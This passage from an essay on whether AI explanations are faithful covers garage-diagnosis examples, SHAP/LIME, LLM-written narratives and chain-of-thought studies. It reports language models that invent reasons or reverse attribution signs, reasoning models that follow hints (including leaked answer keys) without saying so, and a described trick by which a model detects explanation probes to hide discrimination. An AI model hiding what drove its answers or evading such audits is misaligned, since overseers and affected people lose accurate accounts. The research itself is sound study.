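comprehensiveness = confidence with all facts − confidence without the cited facts

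sufficiency = confidence with all facts − confidence with only the cited facts

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model cannot do without the facts it cites, and low sufficiency, because it needs nothing else. (The second name is unfortunate, since a low number means that the cited facts suffice.)

The garage's program has no degrees of confidence, so we set confidence to 1 if the program identifies the filter as the cause and 0 otherwise. A rule does not apply if any fact it needs is missing.

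| Facts cited | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Coughing and age (the trace) | 1 | 0 |
| Coughing and smell (the story) | 1 | 1 |
| Coughing, smell and age | 1 | 0 |

The story gets a perfect score for comprehensiveness because the program no longer reaches its conclusion when the coughing is removed. It fails on sufficiency because it omits the car's age, which the program needs to identify the filter as the cause. But an explanation that cites every fact in the record gets a perfect score on both measures, so a tester also has to penalise explanations for citing more than they need.

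Removing a fact is harder to define for a learned model. A sentence with half its words missing may be unlike anything in its training data, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, raise this concern about a related test, which cuts a model's written reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes.

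### Predicting what the program will do next

A second approach gives the explanation to a reader, who may be a person or another program, and measures how much it helps the reader predict the model's output. Researchers call this simulatability, and Zaman and Srivastava give the formula:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The useful predictions for the car's owner are about changed inputs, such as whether the program would still blame the filter if her car were newer. If a tester changes one of the three facts at a time, a reader without an explanation might guess that the verdict always stays the same.

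| Change | What the program does | Trace | Story | Causal account | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engine does not cough | Drops the verdict | Drops | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| There is no smell of petrol | Keeps the verdict | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
| The car is two years old, not eleven | Drops the verdict | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| **Correct predictions** | | **3 of 3** | **1 of 3** | **3 of 3** | **1 of 3** |

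The trace therefore has a simulatability of 1 − 1/3, or two thirds, and the story has a simulatability of zero. A more charitable reading of the story would not raise its score. The table assumes that the program needed both the coughing and the smell. If the owner thinks that either would have been enough, she will expect the verdict to survive all three changes, as she would have guessed without the story.

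The causal account does as well as the trace, although its writer never looked at the program. From its explanation of dirt and starved engines, the owner can work out that a two-year-old car or a quiet engine would not get the same verdict. Her inference is correct because whoever wrote the program's rules knew about cars.

But its perfect score depends on the changes the tester chose. She could not use the causal account to predict the result for a car seven or nine years old, because it omits the program's cutoff at eight years. It would also lead her to the wrong prediction for the car with the month-old filter, since the program still gives the filter as the cause. With the trace, she could predict all of these results correctly, provided it prints the rules in full.

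A faithful trace can also lead a reader to a wrong prediction. Suppose the garage adds a rule that a smell of petrol also means a fuel fault, and the program tries it only if the rule about coughing fails. The trace for the owner's car stays the same. But if the engine did not cough, the program would infer a fuel fault from the smell and still blame the filter. A reader who thought the coughing was necessary would wrongly expect it not to. The trace correctly reports what the program did, but the reader also needs to know what it would have done if the coughing rule had failed.

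Another test from this family checks which facts an explanation mentions. A researcher inserts a word into the input, and if the model's answer changes, the explanation should mention the word. Siegel and colleagues point out two flaws in this. An explanation that repeats the entire input can never fail. And the test counts a shift in the model's probability for an answer from 49% to 51%, which tips the decision, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%. They therefore measure the size of the shift, as half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers:

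impact = ½ Σ |P(answer before) − P(answer after)|

With two possible answers, the small shift has an impact of 0.02 and the large one 0.48. Their score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the correlation between a word's impact and whether the explanation mentions it, calculated over many such changes.

In the garage example, changing the coughing, the smell and the age has impacts of 1, 0 and 1. The trace mentions exactly the facts with an impact and scores 1. The story mentions the coughing and the smell but not the age, and scores −0.5. An explanation that mentions all three gets no score, because the correlation is undefined when every fact is mentioned.

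Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not depend on what the explanation says about a word. "The coughing proves that the filter is fine, as does the car's age" would also score 1.

### Looking for the steps inside the program

Now suppose the garage replaces its two rules with a table that lists the verdict for each kind of car. The program looks up each car's verdict in the table, and every verdict is the same as before.

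An explanation that cites Rule 1 and Rule 2 would still make perfect predictions and get the same scores on the tests that remove facts, because these tests and predictions depend only on the program's inputs and outputs. But the explanation is now false, because the program never concludes that there is a fuel fault. The error doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to know whether a newer car would get the same verdict, but a mechanic who wants to raise the cutoff from eight years to ten would look for a rule that no longer exists.

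To tell the two programs apart, a tester has to interfere with what happens inside them. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a more complicated system. The usual test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the program on one car and note the value at the step in question.
2. Run it on a second car, but at that step replace its value with the one from the first car.
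3. Work out what the explanation implies should happen after the same replacement, and compare.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines a score for this, the interchange intervention accuracy. For a single step, it comes to:

accuracy = pairs of inputs where the program and the explanation agree after the swap ÷ all pairs of inputs

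The neighbour's six-year-old car also coughs, and according to the explanation it has a fuel fault, as the owner's car does. If the tester copies the neighbour's value for that fault into the owner's run, the program should still identify the filter as the cause. The program with the rules does this. The program with the table has no value for a fuel fault. The only value it holds between the question and the answer is the row number, and if the tester copies the neighbour's row number into the owner's run, the program reads the neighbour's row and does not identify the filter as the cause.

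If we ignore the smell, there are four kinds of car, depending on whether the engine coughs and whether the car is over eight years old. Pairing each kind to copy from with each kind to copy into gives 16 pairs. The program with the rules agrees with the explanation on all 16, and the program with the table agrees on 12, or 75%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar network that gives the right output for all four of its possible inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

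The explanation of the table matches the program's verdicts on 12 of the 16 pairs, but it would match just as many if the tester swapped nothing, because many swaps make no difference to the verdict. The score therefore doesn't show that the explanation is three-quarters faithful. It needs a baseline, just as the story's one correct prediction did.

Deciding where to look in a neural network is a harder problem, because nobody has labelled the value that stands for a fuel fault, and it may be spread over many numbers. Testers therefore search for a way to translate the network's internal numbers into the steps of the explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. In its experiments, even untrained language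 models with random weights got a perfect score.

The garage's table shows how this can happen. Number its rows as follows:

| Row | Engine coughs | Over eight years old | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Clogged filter |
| 2 | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | No | Yes | None |
| 4 | No | No | None |

A tester notices that the row number encodes two facts about a car, since rows 1 and 2 are for cars that cough and odd rows are for old cars. He calls the first fact "fuel fault", swaps only that fact between cars, and translates the result back into a row number. Copying it from the neighbour's car (row 2) into the owner's (row 1) now gives row 1, and the program gives the filter as the cause, as the explanation implies. The results for all 16 pairs match the explanation. The table passes the test, but only because the tester's translation supplied the step he was looking for.

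Most researchers avoid this trivial result by allowing only linear translations, which combine the internal numbers by multiplying and adding. Sutter and colleagues agree that this restriction works, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. A high score is therefore more convincing when the translation is simple and someone has shown that it fails on a network that should not match.

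### When a simplified story is still true

Rudin objected that a simpler model used as an explanation must be wrong somewhere. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended simplified explanations of AI systems by comparing them with the idealised models that scientists regularly use, which are also wrong somewhere. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is not true of any real gas, but the law predicts the pressure in a tyre well enough and helps people understand why it rises on a hot day. On Fleisher's view, a story can leave out most of what a program does and still be true at a higher level.

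*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise account of when a simplification is faithful, although it does not present this as a defence of stories. Meteorologists, for example, explain the weather by grouping molecules of air into larger things, such as fronts and pressure systems, instead of tracking every molecule. The grouping is a faithful simplification if intervening on the details and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention on the summary.

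"The program blames the filter when an old car coughs" passes this test if "old" means over eight years. It merges all ages from nine upwards into one value and leaves out the fuel fault, but nobody who relies on it will predict the wrong verdict. The story about the smell fails however one groups the facts, because no grouping makes the smell affect this program. So a simplification may drop distinctions that make no difference to the output, but it becomes false when it adds a cause that the program does not have. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection with the model's internal workings, and the story about the smell of petrol is an example.

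Leaving something out can also make a story false, depending on what the reader wants to know. Swartout's white lie about potassium is that the program cuts the dose when potassium is below a threshold. If the threshold is right, this is a fair answer for a doctor who asks whether the dose will go down, but it misleads one who asks by how much. Similarly, the ideal gas law fails for a gas that is about to condense, but engineers know this and use something else.

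An average can conceal the cases where a simplification fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 coughing cars that come to the garage are over eight years old. The story "a coughing engine means a clogged filter" then predicts the verdict correctly for those 90 and wrongly for the other ten. The neighbour owns one of those ten, and he is the person most likely to ask for an explanation, because he didn't get the verdict he expected. This is a good reason to measure faithfulness separately for different regions of inputs, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggest. The comparison with science is also incomplete, because physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down, while the reader of a program's story usually doesn't know where the story does.

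### Are these tests of faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests for explanations written by language models do not measure faithfulness. Most of these tests change the input or the explanation and check what the model then writes. They can show that the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, but not that an explanation describes what happened inside the model. The parts of the model that produce the answer and the parts that produce the explanation might not overlap. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They say that their own measure, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, also tests only self-consistency.

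The garage's table supports this objection. An explanation that cites two rules is consistent with all of the table's outputs but wrong about how the program works. How serious the objection is depends on what the explanation claims. "It would not have blamed the filter if your car were two years old" is a claim about inputs and outputs, so a tester can check it directly by changing the age and running the program. "It first concluded that there was a fuel fault" is a claim about a step inside the program, which testing from outside cannot establish. Many stories contain both kinds of claim, and a single score for the whole story doesn't show which kind passed.

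Consistency may not be necessary for faithfulness either. When the garage's program had the extra rule about the smell, its trace was faithful, but a reader could still make a wrong prediction from it.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same models and data and found that the results differed widely, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same thing. Some may work while others do not, so Zaman and Srivastava looked for a way to evaluate them. They needed models whose reasons they knew, so they edited facts that a model relies on. For instance, they made one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should say that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons. A faithfulness test should score each copy's own reason higher than the other copy's, which random choice would do half the time.

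None of the tests beat 50% on every task and model. The most reliable test, which rewords the beginning of the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Another test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, identified the right reason on simple factual questions 82% of the time for one model and 28% for another.

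These results are discouraging, but some of them look worse than they are. A test with only two possible results, "faithful" and "unfaithful", will often give both explanations the same score, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. One such test scored exactly zero, which mainly shows how coarse it is. The edits also do not always work. On one of the four tasks, the models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one in more than half of the pairs, so it is doubtful that the supposedly faithful explanations gave the models' actual reasons. An expert system would avoid this difficulty because its rules are known from the start. It would be easy to run the same experiment with two rule bases that reach the same verdict by different routes, though success there would not guarantee success on a neural network.

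Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found more disagreement. They applied two faithfulness tests to the same explanations and got conflicting labels for about half of them. Part of this may come from the cutoff they chose. One test gives a score, and they counted only the top quarter of scores as faithful. If the other test passed three quarters of the explanations, the two would disagree on at least half, even if they agreed about which explanations were better. Even so, someone selecting faithful explanations would often have chosen different ones depending on which test they used.

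Even within a single test, methods can disagree about whether an explanation mentions something. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three automatic methods to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint, in 10,276 cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. The first method, which looks for particular phrases, rated 74.4% of the cases as faithful. The second, which adds language models as judges, rated 82.6% as faithful, and the third, which requires that the hint carry some weight in the reasoning, rated 69.7%. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that agreement between the methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A percentage of faithful explanations therefore means little unless the researchers also say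 what they counted as a mention.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness and checked whether they also improved on others. Among four tests that damage or reword a model's reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second set. The tests therefore probably have something in common, but a model can evidently learn to satisfy one without satisfying the rest.

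Sun and colleagues also used a test that alters the model itself. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved results on the other tests more consistently, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first set of questions and 23 of 25 on the second. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, but the result gives some support to Parcalabescu and Frank's view that testers need to look inside the model. However, the unlearning test examines only the steps that the model wrote down, so it would miss a cause that the text leaves out, such as the age of the car.

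## Stories told about the predictions of learned models

Most models that score loan applications or predict which students will fail use thousands of learned branches or weights to turn a row of data into a probability. They don't write out reasoning steps that a tester could examine, so researchers built methods that change a model's inputs, observe its outputs and summarise the result as a feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to a prediction. More recently, other researchers have used language models to turn these lists into stories.

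### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

Suppose the garage replaces its two rules with a model that has learned from past repairs. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only two facts, and it gives these probabilities that the filter is clogged:

| | Over eight years old | Eight years old or less |
|---|---|---|
| Engine coughs | 80% | 30% |
| Engine runs smoothly | 20% | 10% |

A learned model gives a car a score of 80% because the car sputters and is eleven years old. The owner wants to know how much each fact contributed to the score.

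LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes up variants of her car, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Variants close to her car count for more. In the notation of Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, slightly simplified, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

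where f is the model to be explained and z runs over the variants. Say that her own car has a weight of 1, cars that differ in one fact have a weight of 1/2, and cars that differ in both have a weight of 1/5. The best fit starts at −10 points, adds 48 if the engine coughs and adds 38 if the car is old. That makes 76% for her car, which is close to 80%. It also makes −10% for a young car that runs smoothly, which is impossible, but LIME tolerates the error because that car is so unlike hers.

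SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value, which, as *llmSHAP* (2025) explains, comes from game theory and measures what each player contributes to a joint result. SHAP starts from a comparison, here a young car that runs smoothly, and switches the facts to the owner's one at a time. The order matters, so it averages over every order:

- **Coughing first:** coughing adds 20 points (from 10% to 30%), then age adds 50.
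- **Age first:** age adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%), then coughing adds 60.

Coughing therefore gets 40 points and age gets 30. SHAP's numbers always add up to the prediction, in this case 10 + 40 + 30 = 80. (In practice it usually compares a case with a sample of others instead of a single one.)

Neither method has made a mistake, but their answers depend on choices that the owner never sees:

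| Method | Coughing | Age |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights above | 48 | 38 |
| LIME, ignoring cars that differ in both facts | 60 | 50 |
| SHAP, compared with a young car that runs smoothly | 40 | 30 |
| SHAP, compared with the neighbour's young car, which coughs | 0 | 50 |

The last row correctly explains why her car got a higher figure than his, but it would badly mislead her if she took it to mean that the coughing was irrelevant.

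The exact total can mislead her too. An old car that runs smoothly gets 20%, but from "age: +30" she might expect 10 + 30 = 40%. The prediction is lower because neither fact has much effect without the other, and SHAP has split their joint effect between them.

### When the numbers miss what the model does

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested a related family of methods, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and checked whether the markings changed. The markings changed with some methods but stayed much the same with others, apparently because those methods mostly picked out edges in the image.

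Two years later Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. A developer can build a model that detects the artificial cases and makes unbiased predictions on them, while discriminating against real applicants. The attributions then hide the input that the model uses to discriminate.

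Some of SHAP's weaknesses can be avoided. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that, for models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP calculates the contributions exactly, without sampling error. These contributions still depend on the comparison used to calculate them. An auditor can also get around Slack's trick without using attributions, by submitting pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the suspect input.

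LIME and SHAP can disagree even when nobody is trying to deceive. Pratama and Tseng trained a model on 32,581 loan applications and explained its predictions with both methods, which shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Some of this variation is probably real, since the same income can be reassuring for a small loan and worrying for a large one, but it means no general statement about income will be right for every applicant.

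*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features. The scores correlated moderately with the size of a feature's effect (0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups) but not with its direction (−0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from chance). Features inside a language model are very different from the columns of a loan application, so this result may not carry over. If it does, it matters for storytelling, because a story can hardly explain a refused loan without saying whether a feature counted for or against the applicant.

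### Giving the numbers to a storyteller

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a table of another model's input values and SHAP values. They asked for a "plausible, fluent story", at most eight sentences long, about why that model could have made its prediction. The SHAP table partly couples these stories, called XAIstories, to the model's computation, because it indicates which inputs mattered. For a second version, called LLMstories, GPT-4 received only the input and the prediction, without any indication of which inputs mattered.

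The stories were plausible, as the request asked, but not always accurate. For example, the table lists one loan applicant as a renter, but in his story he lives in his own house. Over 90% of lay readers found such stories convincing, although five of the data scientists who commented objected that the stories went beyond the facts.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) takes a more cautious approach, splitting the work between a Narrator, which writes the story, and a Grader, which scores it and can block a bad one. For a house whose 2,090 square feet of living space had a SHAP value of 16,382.07, the Narrator wrote that the space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. This puts the table's numbers into a sentence and adds almost nothing else. The Grader's accuracy scores matched people's on 48 of 50 test stories, and it caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones.

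However, better style came with lower accuracy. Without sample stories to imitate, the Narrator scored a perfect 4 for accuracy, but its stories were stiff and long. One handwritten sample improved the style but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Adding samples that the Grader had approved raised it to 3.8. Part of the drop may come from grading errors, because the Grader failed stories that called a file "larger" when it had no information about the size of other files.

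### Two links that both have to hold

A story of this kind is faithful to the model only if the attribution is faithful to the model and the story is faithful to the attribution. Nearly all published checks test only whether the story is faithful to the attribution. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) say openly that they assume the SHAP table is correct. He and Martens (2026) make the same assumption in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*.

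The assumption can hide a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attributions get the direction right for 90% of inputs and the storyteller copies it correctly 95% of the time. The story is then right when both are right, or when two errors cancel out:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

If the errors are independent, a story with three factors has all three directions right 64% of the time, but a study that compared the stories with the table would report 95%.

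Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues designed the check that most later studies use. A second language model reads the story without seeing the table and extracts three things about each factor: its place in the order of importance, the direction in which it pushed the prediction, and the value of the input. An ordinary program then compares these with the table:

accuracy = stated items that match the table ÷ all stated items

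The extraction flagged all 60 stories that the researchers had deliberately corrupted and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. But the "value" it checks is the input, such as a loan of 48 months, not the size of that input's contribution. A story could describe a factor worth one point as devastating and still pass if the order was right. *Explingo*'s accuracy grade does cover the stated contributions.

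Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied the check to 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. Each of five language models wrote a story for each decision from its three largest SHAP values:

| Language model | Input values | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
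| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The better models do about as well as people. Ichmoukhamedov's team wrote 60 such stories by hand and got about 97% of the directions right.

These percentages are for individual facts, and one wrong fact can make a story misleading. He and Martens deliberately started with the worst of four batches, which had 100 stories of four factors each. In this batch, 96% of the directions and 99% of the values were correct, but about 30 stories contained an error, most often in the order of the factors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the stories using a list of the errors, the number with errors fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after the next. Adding a critic to improve the flow of the text made the order less accurate on four of the five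 datasets.

### Errors that make the story more sensible

The mistakes are systematic. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that in 86% of the cases where a story got a factor's direction wrong, it presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. They call these plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. It made this mistake regardless of the person's sex, but mostly about women, who were twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. As a result, its stories got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

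For about a third of the students in that study, all three main factors pointed towards passing, despite the unfavourable prediction. Two of the language models still generated reasons for the prediction, and students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past".

Pratama and Tseng describe a particularly bad case in which a man with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and their model put his chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan contributed by far the most to this prediction. A small language model wrote a fluent story that omitted the loan's size and gave his age, his income and the purpose of the loan as reasons for concern, although all three had attributions that lowered the predicted risk. One story from an old, small model doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that strict instructions are not enough to ensure a faithful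 story, since the prompt contained the correct signs and the story reversed them.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by reversing the signs in the SHAP table, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. They then asked for stories as usual. Depending on the language model, between 15% and 31% of the directions in the stories matched the original table. Ordinary copying errors would have produced about 4%, so the language models had apparently corrected some of the implausible directions.

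That is a serious fault, because learned models do learn nonsensical patterns. If a real model had learned to treat a team's goals as evidence against that team, the SHAP table would show it, and anyone reading the table would know that something was wrong. The story would sometimes hide it. Davis resisted tidying MYCIN's odder behaviour because people had to be able to debug the program, but a storyteller with good general knowledge does this tidying without being asked.

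### Right numbers and an invented reason

A story can pass every one of these checks and still misdescribe the model. Here is one for the car's owner, from the SHAP values of 40 and 30:

> The model predicts an 80% chance of a clogged filter, up from 10% for a young car that runs smoothly. The coughing added 40 points, because a clogged filter lets too little petrol reach the engine. The car's age of eleven years added another 30, because a filter collects dirt over time.

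The story's order, directions, inputs and even sizes are correct, but the model has no input for dirt or the flow of petrol. It has only learned that the garage's records more often list a clogged filter for old cars that cough. Suppose this is because the garage once offered free filters for cars over eight years old, and its mechanics wrote "clogged filter" on the form to claim them. The story would then give dirt as the cause of a pattern that the offer produced.

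The owner whose filter is a month old would be worse off with this story than with the numbers alone. Reading that the age of the car matters "because a filter collects dirt", she could reasonably assume that the model had allowed for the age of her filter, which would give her a reason to trust the verdict. The same causal account helped her see that the verdict was probably wrong when somebody offered it as a fact about cars rather than as an explanation of the model.

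Published stories contain many such additions. In one of the XAIstories, an image classifier mistakes a lighthouse for a missile. Blurring a cloud in the picture changes the classification, so the cloud did matter. The story adds that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail, but nobody had tested this. Van den Bulck and colleagues found a worse kind of addition. GPT-4o mini generated text telling some students that their poor health could significantly affect their performance, even though the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used their health.

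Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ask for these additions in their prompt. They call them assumptions and exclude them from faithfulness because the SHAP table cannot confirm or refute them. To detect unreasonable assumptions, they measured how improbable each sentence is under a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" scores almost three times as high as "Exercise is healthy". The measure separated good assumptions from ones the researchers had made unreasonable by hand, but it did not reliably detect the assumptions in stories written from reversed tables, probably because the language models had generated plausible reasons for those too. It also would not catch the sentence about dirt in the filter, because that sentence is true. The problem is the word "because", which turns a fact about filters into a claim about the model. "The car's age added 30 points. Filters do collect dirt over time,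 but the model has no information about that" would be accurate, though less satisfying to read.

### What a lender has to tell an applicant

American credit law made a similar distinction. As of 2022, the official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, required a lender that refused credit to give reasons that accurately described the factors it had considered or scored. The lender did not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. That year the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned lenders that a complicated algorithm did not excuse them, and that those relying on post-hoc explanations had to be able to confirm that the explanations were accurate. Under that standard, the story that gave a man's income as a reason for concern when it had lowered his score would have been hard to defend, and the causal additions would have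 exposed the lender to risk without meeting any requirement.

Even a perfect attribution may not identify the factors a lender considered. In Pratama and Tseng's model, an earlier default ranked sixteenth in importance among seventeen inputs. The lender's grade for each loan already reflected the applicant's credit history, so the default added little to the model's predictions. A notice based on the attributions would leave out the default. It would describe the model accurately but could mislead an applicant whose default had lowered the grade.

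The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Van den Bulck and colleagues, includes a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A story may well be clearer than a table, but that meets only the requirement of clarity.

### What would show that these stories are good enough

Using a readable model, as Rudin recommends, removes the need for an attribution. A lender or school that keeps an opaque model would have to test both links together, by asking whether someone who has read the story can predict what the model will do. Martens and colleagues ran a test close to this, asking 68 people how a credit decision would probably change if two inputs went up or down. With a story, 65% answered correctly, against 49% with a SHAP plot. That is encouraging, but lay readers find SHAP plots hard to read, so the gain may come simply from using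 sentences. It would be fairer to compare the story with a fixed template, such as "coughing added 40 points and age added 30", which leaves no room for embellishment.

The test should also include models with planted faults, such as one trained on the records of the free-filter offer. The researchers would know what each model had learned, and could count how often readers noticed that something was wrong when given the story, the template or a story written without attributions. Models that have learned something sensible would add little to this test, because a storyteller can describe them correctly by guessing.

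## What language models say about their own reasoning

A storyteller that explains another model's predictions has only the information it is given. When a language model explains its own answer, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so it might have information about its reasoning that an outside storyteller lacks. Researchers disagree about how much of that information the explanation includes.

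### Text written after the answer and text written before it

Suppose the owner of the coughing car describes the problem to a chatbot, which answers that the fuel filter is clogged. She asks why, and the chatbot generates a paragraph about how dirt can keep fuel from reaching an engine. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this kind of free text a natural language explanation and distinguishes it from a chain of thought, which comes before the answer.

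The paragraph about dirt resembles a reconstructed story. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from everything before it. By the time the owner asks why, the text already contains the case and the verdict. The program that produced the story about the smell of petrol had only these two things to work from. The model has also learned from human-written text what explanations look like. Unlike that program, it can still draw on internal values it computed when it first processed the case, but how much it uses them is an open question.

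A chain of thought looks more like a trace, because the steps come first and seem to lead to the answer. But MYCIN stored each rule as it tried it, whereas a language model does a large amount of computation between one token and the next that it doesn't have to write down. Its answer may be fixed before it writes the first step. A chain of thought is more like the garage's program after the garage split it in two, with one half writing a note and the other half searching it. The note affected the verdict but was wrong about the smell.

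Companies now train many models to write long chains of thought, often in a separate "thinking" section before the answer. People call these reasoning models, and most of the recent evidence is about them.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts that favoured a particular answer. In some prompts, the position of the correct options in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority had supposedly endorsed an answer. The models' answers shifted, but *Lie to Me* reports that their chains of thought did not mention the cause. Similarly, the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the far right gave reasons other than position.

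Two years later a team at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

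*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six, which always favoured the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to that option. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as something the answer depended on. The results varied with the kind of hint:

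| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

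The remaining hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed few answers. The models seem to mention a hint more readily when it involves breaking a rule. *Lie to Me* cites another study with a similar pattern, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Checking a model's reasoning may therefore work reasonably well for detecting cheating, but it will often not show whether the model simply deferred to an expert.

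Acknowledgment rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to its more explicit hints, its broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

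Some reasoning that omits the hint may be accurate, because a model whose answer varies between runs can switch to the hinted option by chance. Suppose 100 answers count as influenced, but 10 of them changed by chance, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 70 of the other 90. The measured rate is 70%, but the rate among answers that the hint changed is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Running each question several times with and without the hint would show how large this error is.

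People often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the thinking section. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. When the hint was a supposed earlier answer, only the thinking section mentioned it in 72.2% of cases. That is about twice the rate in the table, perhaps because a text can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. When the hint was a professor's opinion, both the thinking section and the final answer mentioned it in 58.8% of cases. Across all cases, neither mentioned the hint in 11.8%.

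*Lie to Me* interprets the gap between the two texts as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the gap may simply result from the prompts, which asked the model to select exactly one answer. A short reply that names an option leaves little room to explain what led to it. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the model directly whether anything in the prompt had influenced it.

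*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines cases where the cause of an answer is in the model's thinking section. The researchers inserted fragments there that told the model to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. Some reasons were mild, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others expressed hatred of humans. The fragments influenced the models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge this when asked for their reasons, even though the cause was obvious to anyone who could read the thinking section.

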